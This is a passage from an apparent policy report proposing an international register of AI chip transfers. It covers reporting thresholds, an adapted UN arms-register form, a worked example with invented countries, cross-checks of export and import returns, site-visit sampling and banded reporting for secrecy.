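| Used H100 | 15,824 | Covered | Not covered |
| Used A100 | 4,992 | Covered | Not covered |

Under the fixed limit, mid-range gaming cards would become reportable in the third year and basic laptops in the ninth. A country that imports 20,000 data-centre chips and 500,000 mid-range gaming cards every year would report 20,000 items at the start and 520,000 in year six, even though its imports had not changed.

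The indexed limit excludes the gaming cards, but it also stops covering the A100 after one year and the H100 after four. In year six, a country could import 200,000 used H100s without reporting them. Linked together and running at half their peak 8-bit speed, those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about six days.

The index also causes trouble if the forecast is wrong. The limit starts at 8 per cent of the TPP of the leading chip, the B300. If chips improve by only 25 per cent a year, the limit reaches 16 per cent of the leading chip's TPP by year six, and new products that the negotiators meant to include fall below it.

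Thresholds for the size of a purchase also catch smaller orders as chips improve. A minimum of 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations per second per recipient equals about 200 B300s today, but would equal 27 of their successors in year six, fewer than half the packages in one of Nvidia's current racks. Many more universities and ordinary companies would then have to report.

### Short lists and old chips

Raising a threshold keeps the register short, but the chips that drop off it remain useful. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat an anecdote that engineers designed the F-22 fighter with a 958-MTOPS Cray supercomputer. By the time of their report, a mass-produced Pentium multiprocessor chip was about four times as powerful. In its letter, the House committee warns of "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips" and proposes capping China's total computing power at 10 per cent of America's, as well as limiting individual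 chips.

Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms to keep raising the capability of a model trained with a given number of operations. That is a reason to lower limits over time, whereas the computer limits went up. Whether to raise or lower the register's limit depends on what the register is for. If governments want to know who has the newest equipment, they can let the limit rise. If they want to know who could train or run a powerful model, the register needs to cover older chips as well.

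Raising only the limit for gaming and desktop products, perhaps every two years, would remove most of the conflict. The limits for data-centre chips could stay fixed, and any model that once qualified would stay on the list permanently. Keeping old models would add little reporting work, because each adds only one line per trading partner and its imports eventually fall to zero.

### Comparing one year with another

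Any change in a limit can look like a change in trade. Suppose a country imports 10,000 B300s and 30,000 A100s every year, and the register raises its limit from 4,800 to 6,000 in the third year. The published total would fall by 75 per cent that year, from 40,000 to 10,000, because the register would no longer count the A100s.

If governments have reported the number of packages of each model, the secretariat can correct this by applying the new limit to the old returns. The recalculated series is 10,000 in all three years. The secretariat could also continue to publish the series under the old limit, as long as governments kept reporting the A100s.

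Earlier returns can be recalculated under a new limit only if the limit goes up. If the register began at 6,000 and later cut the limit to 4,800, the first years' returns would contain no A100s. Exporters' sales records might fill part of the gap, but governments would have to ask for them years later. It is therefore safer to start with a low limit and raise it than to start with a high one and discover that an important chip is missing.

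With raw counts, the secretariat can also change the metric. When the United States moved from CTP to APP, officials converted several old limits by finding a chip whose CTP matched the limit, calculating that chip's APP and rounding up. A register with counts by model would not need a reference chip, because the secretariat could score every listed model on the new metric and recalculate the series back to the first year.

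The secretariat would need each model's full specifications for this, including speed in every number format, memory capacity and bandwidth, and link speed, even if nobody uses some of those figures at the time. They are easiest to collect when a model is first listed, because ten years later the maker may have withdrawn the data sheet or gone out of business.

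## A worked annual return and how to check it

The choices about units and thresholds determine what an official in each country has to enter on a form once a year. The UN Register of Conventional Arms already has such a form, and most of its columns would need only small changes to suit chips.

### The UN form

The form in the 2016 United Nations report has one page for exports and one for imports. At the top, a government enters its name, the calendar year and a national contact, whose details are for other governments only. Each category of weapon has a row, with columns for the final importer, the number of items, the state of origin (if that is not the exporter) and any intermediate location. Two remarks columns are for describing the item and commenting on the transfer.

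The second column of the imports page is wrongly headed "Final importer State(s)", apparently copied from the exports page. An official who followed it literally would enter their own country in every row and never name the supplier. The small-arms form has the right heading, "Exporter State(s)".

Returns for each calendar year are due by 31 May of the following year, but most arrive late. Only 16 of 59 governments met the deadline in 2014, and 21 of 54 in 2015. A chip register will therefore probably need to publish a provisional edition and correct it later.

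A government with nothing to report should file a nil return. Without one, nobody can tell whether the country bought nothing or forgot to report. According to the 2016 report's figures, nil returns fell from about 60 in 2007 to 14 in 2015, which accounts for more than three-quarters of the drop in all returns (from 113 to 54). The 2016 experts suggested a nil return that lasts up to three years, so that a government has to report again during that time only if it makes a transfer.

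Three years between confirmations is too long for chips, because a country can go from having no AI data centres to having 20,000 accelerators in one year. Annual confirmation would be safer and hardly more work, since UNODA already collects returns through a website, where a nil return could take one click.

### Adapting the form to chips

| UN form | Chip form |
|---|---|
| Category of weapon | Main category or second category, with separate lines for loose dies and loose memory |
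| Final importer | The country where the chips next clear customs as imports |
| Number of items | Number of accelerator packages |
| State of origin, if not the exporter | The country that packaged the chips, on every line |
| Intermediate location | Any country the chips only passed through |
| Description of item (voluntary) | Maker, model and part number (compulsory) |
| Comments | Repairs, returns, temporary exports, and whether the owner stayed the same |
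| No equivalent | Delivery or licence |

In the new importer column, the government of the country where the GPU factory is located enters the country that builds the GPUs into servers, not the one that later buys the racks. A country where the GPUs are only moved from one plane to another is an intermediate location.

An official would choose a model and enter the number of packages, and the website could then fill in the total processing performance (TPP) of each chip, the aggregate TPP and the memory from the register's public list. Officials would not need to enter performance figures themselves, which would prevent mistakes such as using the "sparse" speed from a data sheet.

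The UN form has boxes for departure, arrival, title and control, but none for licences. An annex to the 2016 report advises governments to say in their national reports whether figures show licences or actual transfers, and whether an export is temporary. The chip form should require this information on every line, because a government may have delivery records for some exporters and only licences for others.

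### More detailed reports

The table compares the annual return with the cluster register in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues and with two American reports. The American reporting duties come from *Part 743*, the chapter on special reports in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rules, as it stood in March 2026.

| | Annual chip return | Draft treaty's cluster register | US report on fast computers | US report by chip factories |
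|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | Government | Government | Exporter | Factory |
| What it covers | A year's transfers | Each covered cluster | Each export to certain countries | A quarter's sales of advanced chips to certain designers |
| What it lists | Countries, model, packages | Location, type, quantity, serial numbers, links | End user, model, quantity, serial numbers, performance | Designer, model if known, quantity |
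| When | By 31 May of the next year | At least every 90 days, with 14 days' notice of transfers | By the end of the next month | Within 30 days of the quarter's end |

Unlike the annual return, the treaty's register requires 14 days' notice so that other governments can object before chips move, and its inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. A delivery on 2 January appears in an annual return due almost 17 months later, by which time the buyer could have trained several models. The 30-day deadline for American factories suggests that the few countries that package accelerators could report every six months without much trouble.

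The report on fast computers is the closest precedent for putting performance on a trade form. The exporter lists each computer's model, serial number and adjusted peak performance in weighted teraflops. TPP could replace adjusted peak performance.

The American rule of November 2026 adds another set of reports. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts chips for companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, "provided certain reporting requirements are met". The rule's summary does not list the fields these reports must contain. According to Morrison Foerster, the reporting duty falls on whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips, so it can apply to a local server builder as well as to Nvidia.

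Those reports could be valuable to a register because they cover American cloud companies moving chips to their own data centres abroad, which arms-style reporting handles badly. Other buyers in the five countries need a licence. With the reports and licence records together, the US government should know about nearly every covered chip that goes there lawfully.

A government may not need a new form for its companies. For its reports on conventional arms, BIS takes the quantity and recipient country from the export filings that companies already submit. The same could work for chips if the filings had boxes for model and number of packages. However, BIS's arms figures leave out re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so a register that relied on similar US data would not track chips beyond their first destination.

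### One year in three countries

This example uses three invented countries. Avaria makes accelerators, Belmar builds them into servers, and Cordia runs large data centres. Avaria sends Belmar 21,600 B300s, and Belmar fits them into 300 racks for Cordia. Belmar's own companies also buy 60,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s, and Cordia buys 3,000 H100s directly from Avaria. Every buyer is above the minimum size for reporting.

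The governments of Avaria and Belmar would file these export lines, all of them for deliveries:

| Exporter | Importer | Model | Packages | TPP per package | Aggregate TPP (millions) | Memory (TB) | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avaria | Belmar | B300 | 21,600 | 60,000 | 1,296 | 6,221 | First export |
| Avaria | Belmar | H100 | 60,000 | 15,824 | 949 | 4,800 | First export |
| Avaria | Belmar | H20 | 30,000 | 2,368 | 71 | 2,880 | First export |
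| Avaria | Cordia | H100 | 3,000 | 15,824 | 47 | 240 | First export |
| Belmar | Cordia | B300 | 21,600 | 60,000 | 1,296 | 6,221 | Re-export, packaged in Avaria |

Belmar's import return repeats the first three lines, and Cordia's repeats the last two. The H20s belong in the second category because their TPP is below 4,800. World exports total 114,600 packages, counting the re-exported ones only once.

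The secretariat can now subtract re-exports from imports and work out what each recipient gained. H100-equivalents here use 8-bit speed.

| Unit | Belmar | Cordia | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages | 90,000 | 24,600 | Belmar |
| Aggregate TPP (millions) | 1,020 | 1,343 | Cordia |
| H100-equivalents | 64,500 | 57,600 | Belmar |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 321,000 | 183,000 | Belmar |

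Belmar has almost four times as many new chips as Cordia, but Cordia is ahead by about 30 per cent in aggregate TPP because the B300's TPP reflects its unusually fast 4-bit mode. In 8-bit arithmetic, Belmar is ahead by 12 per cent.

Without the subtraction, Belmar would lead in every unit because its total would still include the B300s. A country that builds servers would then look like a major AI power, even though most of the best hardware had only passed through its factories.

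### When the two returns disagree

Each delivery in the example appears in two returns, the exporter's and the importer's. Comparing these mirror data is the cheapest check a register has, because it needs no inspectors and no new information. When the two returns disagree, the pattern of the differences often shows the cause.

| Cause | Exporter's figure | Importer's figure | Clue |
|---|---|---|---|
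| 40 racks left Belmar in December and reached Cordia in January | 21,600 | 18,720 | Cordia has 2,880 extra the next year |
| Cordia counted racks | 21,600 | 300 | One figure is exactly 72 times the other |
| Cordia counted dies | 21,600 | 43,200 | One figure is exactly twice the other |
| Avaria reported B300 licences for Belmar | 30,000 | 21,600 | The exporter's figure matches its licence records |
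| Avaria named Cordia as the B300s' importer | 24,600 to Cordia | 3,000 from Avaria | Belmar reports 21,600 imports that Avaria does not list |

Some shipments will inevitably leave in one year and arrive in the next, but the usual size of the resulting gap is easy to estimate. If shipments are spread evenly over the year and take a week to arrive, about 2 per cent of the year's trade is in transit on 31 December. If they take five weeks by sea, the figure is about 10 per cent. The gap in the table is 13 per cent because one large order left at the end of the year. If importers also reported the month of departure, which is on the shipping documents, the secretariat could count those racks in the year they were exported before comparing the returns.

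Two mistakes at once are harder to identify. If Cordia counted racks and 40 of them were late, it would report 260. Dividing 21,600 by 260 gives about 83, which is not the size of any rack, so the secretariat would have to ask for an explanation.

Re-export figures depend on good records in the country the chips pass through. In July 2025, Malaysia introduced permits for high-performance American AI chips that are exported, re-exported or in transit, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). In November 2026, Malaysia's trade ministry was checking whether chips imported by Speedmatrix had left the country lawfully. A government with such permits could use them to fill in the re-export lines, but those lines would omit smuggled chips.

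Chips can also change owner without moving. Suppose a Cordian company sells 5,000 B300s to a company from Avaria and leaves them in the same building. If Cordia counted transfers of title, it would report 5,000 exports, while Avaria's customs office would have recorded no imports. Under a rule that counts only physical movement, neither country reports anything, and their figures agree. Cordia could mention the sale in the comments for readers who want to know which country's companies control the chips.

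Mirror data can't show rented computing. If a company in Belmar rents 10,000 of Cordia's B300s over the internet, no chip crosses a border and every return stays correct. Yet companies in Belmar can then use 89,800 H100-equivalents of that year's chips, while users in Cordia can use only 32,300. Belmar also overtakes Cordia in aggregate TPP, by 1,620 million to 743 million.

For a long time, American export law did not cover rented computing either. BIS decided in January 2009 that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to its rules, and repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The November 2026 rule narrows that position for large amounts of computing and certain foreign customers.

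A register could ask governments for a yearly figure on computing capacity rented to foreign customers, but this figure should go in a separate annex, outside the transfer totals, because it measures something different. The same chip can serve a dozen countries in a day, and a contract may specify a speed without specifying a chip.

Low participation will also limit the use of mirror data. From 2012 to 2015, an average of 31 governments a year reported exports to the arms register and 27 reported imports, so for many transfers, probably only one side filed a return. Even when two figures match, they may come from the same false invoice. Comparing returns can reveal honest mistakes and concealment by one government, but not smuggled chips, which are missing from both returns.

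### Checks from outside the returns

A listed chipmaker has to publish its revenue, so an analyst can start by checking the return against the company's accounts. Suppose Avaria's chipmaker reports $930 million of B300 sales to Belmar. At $43,000 each, that is about 21,600 chips. If the analyst knows the average price only to within 20 per cent, the true number could be from 18,000 to 27,000. The analyst could therefore detect a return that left out half the chips, but not one that left out 2,000.

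The accounts may also show the wrong country if the designer's sales figures record only the first buyer. Avellar and Grunewald explain that some customers buy directly from designers such as Nvidia, while others buy from server builders or from resellers supplied by a few big distributors. Financial years often end in a month other than December, so the figures cover a different period from the return.

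Customs data have the same problem with prices, and their product codes are too broad to identify accelerators. They are still useful because two governments publish them every month, long before the annual returns. If Belmar's imports from Avaria under the relevant codes doubled but its return showed no increase, the secretariat would have a reason to ask why.

Outside estimates combine accounts, press reports and supply-chain data, so they are not fully independent of the other checks. They can also be very inaccurate for makers that publish little. Epoch AI's total for the Chinese company Cambricon varies by about a third depending on the assumed speed of the chip alone, so a gap of that size between a return and the estimate would be weak evidence that the return was wrong.

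Checks on the chips themselves are more precise. Avellar and Grunewald use a scale of low, medium and high to rate several checks that the United States could put in place in about a year.

| Method | What the checker does | Effectiveness | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Follows a sample of chips through invoices, waybills and warehouse records | Low | Not invasive |
| Remote video | Views the data centre by camera | Medium | Relatively invasive, during set-up |
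| Site visit | Compares chips and serial numbers with the records | High | Invasive |
| Return request | Asks the user at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips | High | Relatively invasive |
| Response delay | Times the replies from chips to trusted servers | High | Not invasive |

These ratings assume a government with legal power over exporters. A register's secretariat would have no such power, so the most realistic methods for it would be those that need little access. Alternatively, governments could run the checks and share the results.

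The error of a site visit can be calculated. If 5 per cent of the chips on Cordia's list are missing and inspectors check 60 at random, the chance that they find at least one missing is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

If only 1 per cent are missing, the chance falls to 45 per cent, and inspectors would need to check about 300 chips to raise it back to 95 per cent. So a few hundred checks are enough to test a list of 21,600 chips for sizeable fraud. The calculation assumes that inspectors choose the chips themselves and can recognise a fake.

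A visit also differs from a return in that it covers all the chips in the building, including those from earlier years, and not just one year's arrivals. Like returns, American export filings add up shipments and don't show what a site has now, as Avellar and Grunewald point out. Data centres with a special US authorisation already have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. If other operators did the same, inspectors could trace a year's arrivals through the log.

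Response delay limits how far a chip can be from a server, because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip responds within two milliseconds, it is at most 200 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways. This can distinguish a chip in Germany from one in Japan, but not a chip in Singapore from one in a nearby Malaysian data centre. A slow response doesn't show that the chip is far away, since a busy network also causes delay. The method also doesn't cover chips in transit or in a warehouse, where many diversions are likely to happen.

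### Secrecy and reporting in bands

Companies have good reason to dislike detailed returns, which can reveal how much a large buyer orders and what it pays. If a return lists 21,600 chips and customs publishes the shipment's value as $930 million, a competitor can work out that the company paid about $43,000 per chip.

Governments have their own reasons for secrecy. An intelligence agency that imports 8,000 accelerators may not want its neighbours to know. National totals hide such a purchase fairly well in a country like Belmar, with 90,000 new chips, but not in one that imports 9,000. Lists of data-centre addresses are even more sensitive, because they could help someone plan an attack. Scher and colleagues list the risk of leaking sensitive information among the drawbacks of their treaty. The annual return avoids the most serious leaks by leaving out locations and serial numbers.

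A note on the small-arms form in the 2016 United Nations report lets governments give only total quantities for small arms and for light weapons, without separating rifles from pistols. The equivalent for chips would be to report the total number of accelerators without listing models, but that would leave out most of the information.

Reporting each model in bands keeps more of it. Suppose the bands run from 2,000 to 5,000 packages, 5,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 20,000, 20,000 to 50,000 and 50,000 to 100,000. The two recipients would then look like this:

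| | Exact H100-equivalents | Range from the bands |
|---|---|---|
| Belmar | 64,500 | 53,000 to 107,500 |
| Cordia | 57,600 | 52,600 to 131,500 |

The ranges overlap almost completely, so readers could not tell which country had gained more computing capacity. A country could also raise its imports of one model from 21,000 to 49,000 without changing its published return. Bands also distort mirror data comparisons, because an exporter's 21,000 and an importer's 48,000 would seem to agree, while 19,900 and 20,100 would seem to differ.

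It is better for governments to send exact figures to the secretariat and let it decide how much to publish. The secretariat could publish each country's rounded totals for speed and memory bandwidth and withhold the breakdown by model. This works well for a country that imports twenty models, but not for Belmar, because anyone who guesses that Belmar kept only H100s and H20s can calculate the quantity of each from the two totals. With totals rounded to 65,000 H100-equivalents and 320,000 terabytes a second, they would get about 60,600 H100s and 29,200 H20s, very close to the real figures.

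For countries with few buyers or few models, delaying publication by a year protects companies better than rounding the figures, and other governments could still see the exact figures in confidence as soon as they are submitted. The arms register already shares its national contacts' details only with governments, and participants in the Wassenaar Arrangement exchange data on arms deliveries every six months. Some governments will not trust any international secretariat with exact figures. A banded return from them is still better than none, provided the secretariat clearly marks it as banded and leaves it out of any ranking.
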